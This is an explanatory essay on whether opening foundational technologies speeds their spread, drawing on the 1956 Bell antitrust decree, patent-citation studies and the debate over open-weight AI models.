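# Does opening a foundational technology speed its spread? Evidence from Bell Labs, antitrust remedies and open science, and what it implies for open-weight AI

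## Opening a technology and measuring its spread

A foundational technology is one that many later products and inventions build on, such as the transistor, which was used in hearing aids, radios and computers. Its developer can keep it secret, patent it and choose who may use it, or open it by offering it to anyone on the same published terms, free or for a set fee. Governments have sometimes made this choice for the developer. In 1956, an American antitrust settlement required the Bell System, the dominant US telephone company, to license its existing patents for free, and economists have since used the settlement to test whether access speeds up later invention. The same question now arises for artificial intelligence, where some developers publish their models for download and others keep them on their own machines.

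### Patents, licences and royalties

A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using, selling or importing an invention. The USPTO, the US patent office, stresses that it does not give the owner the right to make or sell the invention, because someone else's earlier patent may cover part of it. Patents now generally expire twenty years after the application, while American patents of the 1950s expired seventeen years after issue. After that, anyone may use the invention unless another patent still in force covers it. According to WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, a patent generally applies only in the country or region that granted it.

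A licence is the owner's permission to use an invention, usually given by contract, and a royalty is the payment for it, often a share of sales. Before the settlement, Bell charged royalties of 1 to 6 percent of the net sales price, according to *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017). A firm seeking an ordinary licence must also bargain privately with the owner, who can stall, refuse, or ask for the firm's patents in return.

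Open licensing removes the bargaining. Bell voluntarily began to license its transistor patents in 1952, at a standard rate of $25,000 (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, *Fostering the diffusion of general purpose technologies*, 2021). A compulsory licence also gives access, but a court or another public authority grants it without the owner's free consent. Countries choose their own grounds for doing so. WIPO's *Draft Reference Document on the Exception Regarding Compulsory Licensing* (2019) mentions national emergencies, national security and abuse of the patent right, including failure to put the invention to use. The owner is ordinarily still paid. TRIPS, the intellectual-property treaty of the World Trade Organization (WTO), requires "adequate remuneration", though authorities may consider the need to correct anti-competitive conduct when they set the amount. Bell's zero royalty, set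 decades before TRIPS, was an unusually complete opening.

The effect of opening a technology is harder to measure when the owner chooses to open it, because the owner also picks the technology and the moment, and may pick a technology that was about to spread anyway. A court order removes some of that choice, so economists can more easily separate the effect of the opening from the reasons for it. Bell still had some influence over the outcome, since it had itself proposed compulsory licensing in 1954 as a way to end the lawsuit.

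### What an opening hands over

Legal permission only removes the threat of a lawsuit. The knowledge in a patent is already public before the patent is freed. TRIPS requires applicants to describe an invention clearly enough for "a person skilled in the art" to carry it out. American law has the same rule, called enablement. *Beyond the front page* (Verluise, Cristelli and colleagues, 2025) describes it as requiring a text from which a skilled practitioner could make and use the invention without undue experimentation. An engineer could read Bell's patents without a licence. Written knowledge, which also includes papers, manuals and source code, can therefore be public while permission to use the invention is withheld. After a patent expires, anyone may use the invention, but the best settings for the process may still be in the firm's private notebooks.

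Tacit knowledge is know-how that documents do not convey, such as how to tell when a crystal is growing badly. People learn it by practice or from someone who already has it. Bell offered training along with its transistor licences. Jack Kilby, later a co-inventor of the integrated circuit, got his start with transistors on the ten-day course that came with a licence. When permission and training come together like this, it is hard to tell which of them caused the technology to spread.

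Finally, an owner can hand over a working artefact, such as a cell line, a machine or a program. The recipient can often use it without understanding how it was made. Patent practice sometimes accepts an artefact alongside the written description. Under the Budapest Treaty, for example, member states must recognise the deposit of a microorganism with an international depositary as part of the patent procedure.

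An AI model's weights are an artefact of this kind. They are the numbers that training adjusts to determine how the model responds to an input, and they fit in files that anyone can copy. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service, if at all. A release of weights may come with the other things, such as a broad licence or an account of the training.

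### Using, adapting, reproducing, surpassing

Capability diffusion means that others besides a technology's originator gain the ability to use, adapt, reproduce or surpass it. A claim that a technology "has spread" means little unless it specifies which of these four abilities has spread.

A firm used the transistor if it bought finished components and soldered them into a hearing aid. It adapted the transistor if it modified the device or designed a product around it for a new purpose, as Sony did with the pocket transistor radio it had released by 1957. It reproduced the transistor if it made ones as good as Bell's in its own plant. Kilby's integrated circuit, which put several components on one piece of semiconductor, went beyond what Bell had opened. For an AI model, the corresponding levels are running it, training it further on one's own data, training an equal model from scratch, and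 training a better one.

People may be able to use an artefact as soon as they have it. Reproducing it usually also takes written and tacit knowledge, plus equipment and money that no licence supplies. So opening a technology can make it much easier to use but hardly any easier to reproduce.

Delay does the most harm when the technology is a general-purpose technology, one that is used across most of the economy, keeps improving, and prompts inventions in other fields. Nagler and colleagues point to a feedback loop in which improvements in the core technology stimulate inventions in the industries that apply it, and those inventions give people reason to improve the core again, so a delay in either slows the other.

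### Acceleration

The quantity of interest is time. For a given group and a given level of capability,

acceleration = date without the opening − date with the opening.

Take an invented case. A government opens a battery patent in 2000, and one firm's dates come out as follows.

| Level | With the opening | Without it | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using | 2000 | 2003 | 3 years |
| Adapting | 2001 | 2005 | 4 years |
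| Reproducing | 2006 | 2007 | 1 year |
| Surpassing | 2011 | 2011 | 0 years |

The firm saves three years on use because it would otherwise have negotiated over a licence until 2003. It saves only one year on reproduction because it had to build a factory and train a workforce either way. Another firm, such as one that already held a licence, might save no time on any measure. The savings can also be negative, because a firm that can have the old battery for free may put off work on a better one.

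A patent's expiry date roughly limits how much permission alone can do. If the battery patent would have lapsed in 2004, the order of 2000 brings free legal use forward by only four years, though those years may have later effects. The Bell patents in the main sample of Watzinger and colleagues would have expired in 1960 on average, so the 1956 settlement gave the public roughly four extra years of free use.

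Nobody ever observes the "without" column. Activity often jumps after an opening, but that is weak evidence that the opening caused the jump. Suppose that ten firms sold products based on the battery in 1999 and sixty did in 2003. Perhaps the number was already doubling about every eighteen months, which would have produced about sixty firms anyway. Perhaps demand for portable devices took off in 2001 for unrelated reasons, or officials opened this patent because they expected a boom. Firms may also have switched from an equally good battery, leaving the total amount of invention unchanged. And if firms had expected the order since 1998, they may have delayed projects until it came, which would make activity look unusually low before the order and unusually high after it. In each case, any acceleration from the opening is smaller than it looks, or zero.

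### Counting follow-on inventions

To estimate the missing column, economists need a measure of follow-on innovation, meaning later inventions that build on an earlier one, and something to compare it with. No census of these inventions exists, so most studies count patent citations. A patent lists earlier patents that bear on it, and the US patent office has printed that list on the front page since 1947. An inventor who built on a freely licensed Bell patent still had to cite it, so citations still track follow-on work after a patent's owner can no longer exclude others from using the invention. Researchers usually drop self-citations, which come from the owner's own later patents, to measure what other people did.

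The comparison comes from a control group of similar patents that nobody opened. The standard method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the control group from the change in the opened group. *Life Sequence Transformer* (2025) describes the method's most famous application, in which Card and Krueger compared fast-food employment in New Jersey before and after the state raised its minimum wage in April 1992. They used neighbouring Pennsylvania to estimate what would have happened without the rise.

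The calculation for patents, shown here with invented numbers, uses total citations from other companies in the five years before and the five years after an opening.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened patents | 300 | 390 | +90 |
| Control patents | 200 | 230 | +30 |
| Difference | | | +60 |

Without the opening, the opened patents would have gained 30 citations like the others and reached 330. They gained 90, so the estimated effect is 60 extra citations, or about 18 percent (60/330). Looking only at the opened patents would have put the effect at 90, and comparing the two groups only afterwards would have put it at 160.

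Even this estimate depends on whether we assume the two groups would have grown by the same number of citations or by the same percentage. The control group grew by 30 citations, or 15 percent. Growth of 15 percent would have taken the opened patents to 345 citations, which makes the effect 45 citations, or 13 percent. The two methods give the same answer if both groups start from the same level, which is one good reason to match them. Watzinger and colleagues compared 4,533 Bell patents with 70,180 others of the same publication year and technology class that had drawn the same number of citations before the lawsuit began in 1949.

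The method rests on three assumptions, which *MSE-Optimal Difference-in-Differences Estimator* (2026) sets out. One is parallel trends, which means that both groups would have changed by the same amount if nobody had opened the technology. Researchers cannot verify this, but they can check whether the groups moved together beforehand. Another is no anticipation, which means that nobody reacted in advance. This is doubtful for any long lawsuit, and citations to Bell's patents started to rise in 1955, a year before the settlement.

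The remaining assumption, no spillover, is that the opening did not affect citations to the control group. This is the most doubtful assumption here because the control patents come from the same fields as the opened ones. Suppose the opening in the table produced no new inventions, and each group would have gained 60 citations without it. If inventors cite the free patents instead of the controls in 30 cases, the opened group ends at 390 and the control group at 230, the same figures as above. The whole 18 percent could therefore be substitution, so a serious study has to test for it separately.

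A percentage increase in citations must also be converted into time to show how much opening the patents sped up their spread. If the opened patents receive 390 citations in five years at a steady pace, or 78 a year, they pass 330 after about four years and three months, roughly nine months sooner than they would have without being opened. This conversion treats all citing inventions as interchangeable, so it is of very little use for estimating how much sooner a breakthrough that depends on one particular invention would arrive.

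### What citations miss

Patent examiners and attorneys, rather than inventors, add most of the citations on a patent. Using US patent office records that mark who added each citation, Alcácer and Gittelman (2006), in *Patent Citations as a Measure of Knowledge Flows*, found that examiners had added two-thirds of the citations on the average patent, and all of them on 40 percent of patents. Verluise and colleagues propose counting references in the body of the patent text instead, which are more likely to come from the inventor, but their data are best from 1976 onward, too late for studying the 1950s. An examiner's citation is poor evidence that the inventor learned anything from the older patent, but it still indicates that the two inventions are technically close. And if examiners treat opened and control patents alike, their citations will mostly add noise to the comparison rather than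 bias.

Citation counts also miss inventions that nobody patents, which is a larger gap. *Innovation, Patenting and Appropriability* (Mezzanotti and Simcoe, 2025) used a US Census survey covering 2008 to 2015 and found that 1.4 percent of firms with five or more employees obtained patents. Those firms did 87 percent of private research and development, so patents do cover the firms where most of the spending happens. But only about a quarter of the firms that reported any research patented. Across all firms, 14 percent considered trade secrets at least somewhat important, while 5 percent said the same of patents on how an invention works. Such patents had some importance for 53 percent of firms in the life sciences and 15 percent in information technology, so citation counts will miss more in software than in drugs.

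Citations also do not cover all four levels of capability. They capture some of the adapting and surpassing, but a patent requires something new, so a firm that merely uses an opened technology, or copies it perfectly, is not counted. Citations do not measure consequences either, since a patent on a safer valve and a patent on a deadlier shell each add one to the count, and a criminal who uses an opened technology adds none.

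## Four views of what openness does

Much of the disagreement about openness is over who gained an ability, what they did with it, and whether the originator kept inventing, which citation counts don't measure. Four views recur in the arguments over Bell's patents and AI models, and some people hold more than one.

### Openness speeds progress and lets newcomers in

Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, was one of the newcomers. In 1957 he and seven colleagues founded Fairchild Semiconductor, which later sold the first commercial integrated circuit. In *The Role of Fairchild in Silicon Technology*, Moore (1998) recalled that only one of the eight had worked with semiconductors before joining their previous employer, the Shockley Semiconductor Laboratory. By his account, Bell licensed its patents, opened its research results to interested licensees and held a conference to review the technology.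 Shockley's laboratory had the conference documents, and the group started from those and the published literature when it set out to make a new kind of silicon transistor.

In remarks that Watzinger and colleagues quote, Moore called the 1949 antitrust lawsuit against Bell one of the most important developments for the commercial semiconductor industry. He also directly linked Bell's liberal licensing to the decisions of Bell scientists to leave, including William Shockley, whose laboratory helped start Silicon Valley. Gilbert (2019), in *Compulsory Licensing*, writes that Moore credited the 1956 settlement instead. Bell had been offering transistor licences at a standard price since 1952, before the settlement made them free. If the lawsuit was the cause, then licences at a published price, offered under legal pressure, were enough to start the industry, and making them free may have added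 little for transistors.

Peter Grindley and David Teece made a much larger claim in a 1997 article on licensing in electronics, calling the licensing policy of AT&T, Bell's parent company, "one of the most unheralded contributions to economic development". They thought it had possibly created far more wealth than the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for rebuilding Western Europe after the Second World War. Defending that comparison would require an estimate of how much of the transistor industry would have grown up without the policy.

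Gilbert, an economist at Berkeley, argues that opening a technology might help because a dominant firm with many patents can keep out rivals who would develop the technology in new directions. Besides Bell, his main example is Xerox, which settled an antitrust case in 1975 by agreeing to license any three of its copier patents free and the rest for at most 1.5 percent of the licensee's sales. Before the settlement, Xerox had mainly made copying faster and better. Afterwards, Kodak brought out a copier with a document feeder, and Savin introduced a "convenience copier" for a market that Xerox had ignored. Gilbert concedes that Bell and Xerox are only anecdotes, and he relies more on statistical studies of follow-on patents.

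He supports compulsory licensing only as an occasional remedy against a firm that dominates its market. He would strongly oppose its widespread use, because frequent orders would undermine the incentive to invent. He also points out that a court has to set royalties and police them, that rivals who share sensitive information may find it easier to collude, and that a licence may achieve little unless the owner also passes on its know-how. He would rather make patents harder to get.

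An originator may also share for its own benefit. According to PBS, Mervin Kelly, the president of Bell Labs, thought the best way to improve the transistor was to encourage other laboratories. While the lawsuit was still pending, he also wanted to show that Bell shared its inventions willingly.

Advocates of open AI models make similar arguments. *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* (Atkinson, 2025) criticises many of them. Atkinson, a former in-house counsel at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), one of the leading open developers, quotes Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, who welcomed a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek as "a proof point that open source will win". He also quotes Shawn Presser, who compiled a disputed collection of books for training AI. Presser said that without such resources only billion-dollar corporations could create large language models. Atkinson accepts that open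 models have advantages for research, since scientists can, for example, repeat an experiment on exactly the same model and study its internal workings.

Ordinary users may care more about price. *Beyond DeepSeek*, an analysis from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, found that DeepSeek's models appealed to users because they were free to use and adapt, fairly cheap to run, and good enough for many purposes, even where other models performed better.

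If this view is right, the number of inventions that build on an opened technology should grow faster than the number in a control group. Small and new firms should account for most of the difference, since they have the least bargaining power when they seek an ordinary licence. Some of the new products should also be kinds that the originator had neglected, as happened with copiers.

### Openness speeds rivals and people who would do harm

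Critics of open release can accept nearly all of this. They object that openness speeds the technology's spread to everyone, including hostile governments and criminals. The strictest critics conclude that developers should not freely release their most capable systems.

In the case of AI, the argument starts from the control a developer gives up. The developer of a closed model can refuse dangerous requests and close abusers' accounts, but neither is possible once someone has downloaded the weights. Atkinson writes that users can easily remove the safeguards from a downloaded model, sometimes without meaning to, and that nobody can retract personal data embedded in weights that have spread. His examples of misuse are disinformation, sexual images of people who did not consent, and images of child sexual abuse. He accuses leading supporters of open AI of systematically underestimating deliberate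 misuse, or of dismissing it as a harm to be accepted in exchange for knowledge.

Atkinson supplies several premises of the case for keeping models closed but does not draw that conclusion. He sees nothing inherently wrong with open models and wants the law to hold them to the same standards as closed ones, with a narrow exemption for non-commercial research. The case for withholding a model also depends on the model adding a lot to what a wrongdoer could already do, and on the likely damage outweighing the benefits to everyone else. Both conditions become more plausible as models become more capable, so the argument is mainly about the strongest systems.

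A separate argument concerns rival states. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, describes but rejects it in a South China Morning Post interview reposted in Climateer Investing's *China vs. USA* (2026). He says many people in American national security circles see AI as a sprint that will end within a few years, when one country builds an artificial general intelligence and gains a permanent technological lead and a decisive military advantage. If they are right, helping a rival save even six months could be disastrous. Even then, an open release might help the releasing country by speeding up its researchers more than its rival's.

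Timing also matters for misuse. Suppose a developer has a model that finds flaws in software, and firms need three months to repair what it finds. If the developer releases the weights on 1 January, attackers and firms start together, and attackers can exploit the flaws until April. If the developer instead gives the model only to selected firms, and attackers do not get an equal model until July, those firms finish their repairs before attackers can begin. But a firm that the developer left out also has to wait until July, so it faces the same three months of exposure, but later, from July to October. The case for closure is therefore strongest where the developer can reach most of the defenders and attackers would need a long time to get an equal model without the release.

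If this view is right, we should see open releases measurably speed up rivals, and some people use open models to do harm that they could not have done with a closed model or no model.

### Permission is seldom the bottleneck

Ding's work suggests a reason to doubt both the hopes and the fears. He distinguishes a country's innovation capacity, its ability to produce inventions that are new to the world, from its diffusion capacity. *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2024) defines diffusion capacity as the ability to spread and adopt innovations across productive processes after they first appear. In the interview, Ding asks which country can get breakthroughs from its leading laboratories to small and medium-sized businesses in Iowa or in Qinghai, an inland Chinese province.

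Ding uses electricity as his historical example. He regards the Soviet Union as a leader in electrical innovation, but says that the United States had diffused the technology most widely by 1970. Even in America, the productivity gain came four decades after the first electric dynamo, because it depended on complementary inventions such as steam turbines. In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race*, he therefore argued that the United States should prepare for a "diffusion marathon" in AI rather than a sprint.

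Ding thinks skills largely determine who does well in such a marathon. Interviewed in Kuo's *Is China Gaining Ground*, he emphasizes schools and training institutions that widen the base of engineers who can work with a general-purpose technology. China can have excellent laboratories and still lag in building that base. Ding's *China's AI Implementation Gap* points to the country's limited adoption of earlier information technologies and to regulatory obstacles. Stanford HAI, however, finds that Chinese open models seem to be overtaking American ones in how widely people use and build on them, though it warns that nobody can measure this fully. The two findings are compatible, because a country's developers can supply the world with models that its own factories and hospitals are slow to adopt.

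Ding is writing about national power and does not argue that licences are useless, but his account implies that a free technology released in two countries on the same day should spread much faster in the one with more trained people. Opening it should do little where such people are scarce. Moore's recollections fit this quite well. Fairchild's founders had Bell's documents, but they could not buy silicon crystals or suitable furnaces, so they had to build the equipment themselves.

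For AI, the scarce inputs also include computing power and money. Atkinson cites an estimate that Google spent $191 million training its Gemini Ultra 1.0 model. He also notes that by 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI claimed to have more than 200,000 of the specialised chips needed for such work. The shortage mainly holds back people who want to reproduce or surpass a model, since running a finished one takes much less of both.

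Finally, a newcomer needs customers. Watzinger and colleagues argue that free patents do little for entry when the patent owner also controls the market. Bell's local telephone companies bought all their equipment from Bell's own manufacturer and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. Economists call it foreclosure when a dominant firm shuts its rivals out of customers or inputs in this way. Gilbert describes a milder case. A 2002 antitrust settlement required Microsoft to license the protocols that Windows computers use to communicate with servers, and only a few dozen firms signed up. But the plaintiffs complained of poor documentation and high fees, so the terms may have been as much of an obstacle as the market.

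Atkinson expects large technology firms to keep their dominance in AI for similar reasons. They have the data, the capital and the users, and most small businesses find it easier to pay for a ready-made service than to run a model themselves. Openness can even help the large firms. Meta released PyTorch, a set of tools for building AI, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors in 2023 that the tools' wide adoption made it easier to integrate outside developers' work with Meta's systems. Atkinson also points to the rise in these firms' market values since 2022, but this is weak evidence. Microsoft's value could have doubled while thousands of small firms built successful products on open models, and share prices don't show what would have happened without those models.

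### Sharing weakens the motive to invent

Marcus Finnegan, a patent lawyer in Washington, argued forcefully against compulsory licences in 1977, when the United States was looking for alternatives to oil and some politicians wanted to make the owners of energy patents license them. In *The Folly of Compulsory Licensing*, he wrote that investors would not risk their money on unproven technology without exclusive rights to what came of it: "What is available to all will be invested in by none." He cited a study in which it took an average of nine years to get from a workable concept to the start of commercial development, and another five to complete it. An investor who waits fourteen years for a return will care a great deal about whether a competitor can use the result without having shared the risk.

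The argument depends on what inventors expect. Suppose a project costs $100 million and will earn $150 million if the company keeps exclusive rights, but only $60 million if the government opens the technology. If *p* is the probability of an order to open it, the expected earnings in millions are 150 − 90*p*. A company that cares only about the average outcome will go ahead as long as *p* is below about 56 percent. A weaker project, which would earn $110 million with exclusive rights and the same $60 million if opened, is worth starting only if *p* is below 20 percent. With these numbers, a rare order against a dominant firm would deter few projects, while a general rule would stop both of these. Gilbert and Finnegan could therefore agree, since Gilbert defends rare orders and Finnegan was attacking a statute.

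Much of their apparent disagreement about who gains also comes from the kind of opening each has in mind. Gilbert expects small firms to benefit when a dominant firm has to share. Finnegan feared that a large company would use the statute to obtain a small inventor's patent and beat the inventor with its bigger factories and sales force. He granted that the public might benefit in the reverse case, where a dominant corporation licensed its patents to smaller ones.

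Finnegan also objected that a firm has less reason to do its own research if it can count on getting its competitors' results, and he called such arrangements a "technology insurance policy". Without a licence, the firm would have to wait or invent a way around the patent, and inventing around it might produce something better. He also expected inventors to turn to trade secrets, especially for manufacturing processes, which are hard to work out from the finished product, so a law meant to spread knowledge would leave less of it public.

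Finnegan pointed to the government's patents to show that free licences fail. The government held more than 27,500 patents at the end of the 1975 fiscal year and had generally offered free, non-exclusive licences to anyone, but by one estimate fewer than 10 percent of those available had been licensed. He also cited a Senate subcommittee's survey of 81 defendants whom antitrust judgments had required to license patents for reasonable royalties. In 31 cases they had issued no licences.

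Finnegan blamed the lack of exclusivity, at least for the government's patents. The same figures are also consistent with the view that permission is seldom the bottleneck, and that few firms had the skills, money or desire to use these inventions. The figures may also understate how much firms used the government's patents. By Finnegan's own account, the government had not enforced its right to exclude anyone, so companies had little reason to ask for a licence before using a patented invention.

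In AI, Atkinson applies the incentive argument to the people whose work goes into the models, warning that developers who disregard the rights of writers and other creators undermine the system that encourages people to produce and share the data AI needs. A similar worry applies to developers. If a company expects a government to make it publish its weights, or expects competitors to copy its model by distillation (training their own models on its outputs), it may spend less on the next model or reveal less about how it works. A voluntary release is different because the company has presumably decided it will gain more than it loses.

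People who hold this view expect firms that have had to share, and firms that think they may be next, to spend less on research or become more secretive. The second group is much harder to study. A surprise order against one company might barely affect that company's research but still discourage other firms for years.

### Where the views part

The arguments of Moore's admirers and of the critics of open AI both depend on openness speeding up a technology's spread substantially, while Ding's argument suggests that the speed-up will often be small. A small average speed-up would not entirely reassure the critics, because a release that saves most users a few weeks could still save a competent criminal several years.

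Bell's early licensees received both permission and know-how. To learn whether permission alone is enough, it would help to find inventions that became free to use while their owners kept the practical knowledge to themselves.

The gains from openness could go to small firms, as Gilbert expects, or to companies that already have the customers, as Atkinson expects. Foreign competitors could gain more than either. A total count of new inventions would not distinguish these outcomes, so the data have to identify the inventors.

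The views differ on what the originator does next. Kelly expected Bell to benefit from other laboratories' improvements, while Finnegan expected originators to retreat into secrecy or cut back. Gilbert finds little evidence that past orders caused harm, but most of the evidence concerns firms that received orders rather than firms that feared receiving one.

The historical record may not apply to AI. People need far less training to run a downloaded model than they did to make transistors, so the record may understate how fast open weights spread. It is an even poorer guide to misuse, because patents held back only people who were afraid of being sued.

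## Did free access to Bell's patents speed invention by others?

Bell's free licences resulted from a failed attempt to break up the company. On 14 January 1949 the US government sued AT&T and its manufacturer, Western Electric, for monopolising telephone equipment. Western made more than 90 percent of the country's telecommunications equipment. The government wanted to separate Western from AT&T and split Western into three competitors. It also wanted AT&T to buy equipment by competitive bidding, and Bell to license its patents for reasonable royalties.

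The Defense Department did not want Bell broken up. Bell Labs had helped invent the Allies' radar in the Second World War and later ran Sandia, one of the main nuclear weapons laboratories. With the department's support, Bell got the lawsuit frozen in early 1952 by arguing that the Korean War effort needed the company. After President Eisenhower took office in 1953, Bell lobbied the government to drop the case, and Attorney General Herbert Brownell asked it to suggest concessions "with no real injury". Bell's list of June 1954 included one major concession, an offer to license all its patents for reasonable royalties. Defense Secretary Charles Wilson wrote to Brownell that separating Western Electric from Bell would be "contrary to the vital interests of our nation". In December 1955 the Justice Department told AT&T that it was ready to settle along the lines of Bell's list.

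Judge Thomas Meaney signed the consent decree, a court-approved settlement, on 24 January 1956. According to *United States v. Western Elec. Co., Inc* (U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey, 1981), the court had taken no testimony and decided no issue of fact or law. So no court ever established whether Bell had used its patents to block rivals.

The decree made 7,820 patents, or 1.3 percent of all unexpired US patents, available without royalties. Bell could still charge reasonable royalties on patents issued later, but it had to license them to anyone who applied. It also had to give American companies technical information about its equipment and stay out of every business except telecommunications. The trade magazine Broadcasting Telecasting reported that companies using the free licences had to license their own patents to AT&T for a reasonable fee.

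Three large companies, RCA, General Electric and Westinghouse, did not get the free licences. They already had a 1932 cross-licensing agreement with Bell, known as B-2. The Justice Department charged that this agreement had divided the electronics market, with telephone inventions going to AT&T, radio and television to RCA, and power equipment to the other two. The exception later gave economists a comparison group of companies that worked in similar fields to Bell but gained nothing from the decree.

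### The estimate

The decree is useful for studying the effects of licensing because it did not change Bell's structure, so fewer other things changed at the same time. It also covered far more than telephone technology, since Bell Labs had done basic science and a great deal of war work. Watzinger and colleagues found that 58 percent of the freed patents had their main use outside telecommunications, in industries where Bell did not compete.

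The main sample contains only patents published before 1949, because Bell might have changed what it patented after the government sued. Of these 4,731 patents, 4,533 had close enough matches for the comparison described in the first section.

The two groups drew almost the same number of citations each year until 1954. Bell's patents moved ahead in 1955 and stayed ahead until about 1960. People already had reason to expect the decree's terms by 1955, which may explain why the rise began before the decree. AT&T's shares had gained about 11 percent relative to other large companies by early 1954, around the time that Bell's managers met the Attorney General, and they hardly moved in response to the decree. The *New York Times* reported the settlement talks in May 1955. The strongest evidence is Bell's own behaviour, because its pending patents began to come out more slowly than other companies'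 in the first half of 1955. This makes sense if Bell knew that a patent issued after the decree could still earn royalties.

The results in Watzinger and colleagues' 2017 working paper give the following averages, in citations from other companies per hundred patents per year.

| | 1949–1954 | 1955–1960 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell patents | 17.9 | 13.5 | −4.4 |
| Matched patents | 18.3 | 11.9 | −6.4 |
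| Difference | | | +2.0 |

Citations to both groups fell because old patents attract fewer citations. Without the decree, citations to Bell's patents would have fallen to about 11.5 a year per 100 patents, so the extra 2.0 are a 17 percent increase. Given the statistical uncertainty, the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 28 percent. The absolute gain is small. Over the six calendar years, it adds up to 568 citations for the patents published before 1949. If the later patents gained equally, the total is 938, which the authors round to 1,000.

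The authors also value the additional patents at up to $5.7 billion, based on how the stock market reacted to other patents. This is an upper limit because it assumes that none of the citing inventions would have existed without the decree.

Young and small inventors and companies accounted for about 70 percent of the increase. The economists put an inventor or company in this group if it had filed its first patent less than ten years before citing Bell and had fewer than ten patents before 1949. Citations from this group rose by 32 percent, while citations from everyone else rose by about 6 percent, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A likely reason is that Bell had preferred to license its patents in exchange for licences to other companies' patents, and new companies had few patents to offer.

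These percentages come from the working paper. The abstract of the article that Watzinger and colleagues published in 2020 gives no percentages but reports the same pattern, a lasting increase in innovation only outside telecommunications. The American Economic Association's *Antitrust and innovation* (2021), a summary of the published article, differs from the working paper in saying that the two groups of patents diverged in 1956 rather than 1955 and in valuing the additional patents at up to $5.8 billion. A 1956 start would fit the timing of the decree better, with less need to assume that people anticipated it.

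Another version of the study, *Antitrust, Patents, and Cumulative Innovation*, put the rise in citations at 7 percent. In the working paper, other ways of choosing the matched patents give rises of roughly 9 to 12 percent. So 17 percent is towards the top of these economists' estimates.

### How much time the decree saved

The decree freed the patents in the main sample an average of about four years before they would have expired, and the full set of 7,820 an average of about seven and a half years before. The time gained varied widely by issue date. A patent issued in 1939 would have expired during 1956 anyway, while one issued in December 1948 had almost ten years left.

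The matched patents were as old as Bell's, so they expired at about the same time. Bell's patents lost their lead around 1960, when the average patent in both groups had expired. This timing is good evidence that the licences caused the lead. If engineers had simply become more interested in Bell's kind of technology, we would not expect the lead to disappear just as the patents expired.

The method from the first section converts the rise in citations into time. At 11.5 citations a year, a hundred Bell patents would have collected 69 citations in six years. At 13.5 a year, they reached 69 after about five years and one month, or eleven months sooner. Given the uncertainty in the estimate, the gain is between five and sixteen months. So about four years of earlier free access moved the running total of follow-on patents forward by roughly one year. The gain is smaller than four years because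 companies could already buy a licence from Bell for a few percent of sales, and many follow-on inventions would have appeared on time without a free licence.

### Why telecommunications saw little of it

Almost none of the additional citations came from patents on telephone equipment, the subject of the lawsuit. Watzinger and colleagues sorted the citing patents by how likely each one's technology class was to be used in making telephone equipment. The increase was smaller in classes more closely tied to telephones. Communications was the largest field among the freed patents, at 31 percent, but citations from new communications patents did not rise. Citations from patents on electrical devices rose most.

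The authors blame foreclosure. Bell's local telephone companies still bought from Western Electric, so a rival with a free licence had almost nobody to sell to. A witness told Congress that permission to manufacture was useless "if there is no market in which you can sell the product". In May 1954, Assistant Attorney General Stanley Barnes had already suggested that licensing at reasonable rates was "only good window dressing". In 1959, a House subcommittee called the decree "devoid of merit". Bell kept control of the market until a second lawsuit, filed in 1974, led to its breakup.

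Telecommunications probably had not run short of ideas, since inventors, including Bell's own, cited Bell's telecommunications patents at least as often as its other patents, both before and after the decree.

In telecommunications, though, the evidence supports "little effect" better than "no effect". The study also counted all new patents in narrow technology groups, whether or not they cited Bell. In communications, groups that contained a freed Bell patent gained 1.4 more applications a year than groups that did not, a statistically significant increase, compared with 2.7 elsewhere. The study's finding that small companies responded only outside telecommunications also depends on measuring the rise in citations as a number rather than a percentage. For every hundred Bell patents, these companies made 1.1 additional citations a year outside the field and 0.3 inside it. Without the decree,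 they would have made only about 0.9 inside it, so the additional 0.3 is a rise of a third, similar to the rise elsewhere. The numbers are too small to tell whether the rise inside telecommunications was real.

### What Bell did

Bell built less on its own earlier patents after the decree. Its citations to them fell by 0.6 per hundred patents a year, but other companies' citations rose by 2.0, so the authors conclude that the decree increased follow-on invention overall. They estimate that total citations, including Bell's, rose by 1.6, or about 13 percent, though this estimate is only weakly statistically significant.

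The decline was still large for Bell, which made roughly a third fewer such citations than the 1.9 or so it would otherwise have made. Some of this probably reflects a shift in what Bell worked on, because it could no longer enter other industries and a larger share of its new patents related to telecommunications.

Bell kept investing in research. Its laboratories employed 10,000 people in 1955 and 12,000 in 1960, and AT&T's research spending stayed at about 0.5 percent of its revenue. Watzinger and colleagues found that Bell filed slightly fewer patents than it would have if it had kept its 1946–1948 share of patents in each field.

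Bell had unusual reasons to continue its research after opening its patents. Regulators set the return it could earn on its telephone business, so it had little to gain by cutting research. It could also charge royalties on new patents, at rates similar to the old ones. A company that depended on sales of one invention might respond very differently if it had to give that invention away.

### Could something else explain the rise?

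For most of the portfolio, citations to Bell's patents probably did not rise because prosecutors had picked patents that would have drawn more citations even without free licences. The government freed the patents outside telecommunications only because Bell happened to own them. Other events of the time do not seem to explain the rise either. IBM and RCA also had to license patents under decrees of 1956 and 1958, but the estimate stays the same without the citations connected with those companies' patents. It also barely changes without the computer patents, or without the transistor patents, which Bell had been licensing since 1952. People who left Bell did not cause the increase, since citations from former Bell inventors and their collaborators fell while citations from unconnected inventors rose.

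A more serious possibility is that a general boom in Bell's fields may have caused the rise. To test this, the study looked at companies for which the decree changed little or nothing. If the licences caused the rise, these companies should show a smaller one. The table gives citations per hundred Bell patents per year, with 95 percent margins of error. "Expected" is the number the study's results imply without the decree. The exempt companies include ITT, which already shared patents with Bell.

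| Citing companies | Expected | Change | Percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier Bell licence | 8.9 | +1.6 ± 1.0 | +18 |
| Earlier Bell licence | 2.5 | +0.4 ± 0.6 | +16 |
| Exempt from the decree | 1.0 | +0.2 ± 0.2 | +20 |
| Foreign | 3.0 | 0.0 ± 0.4 | 0 |

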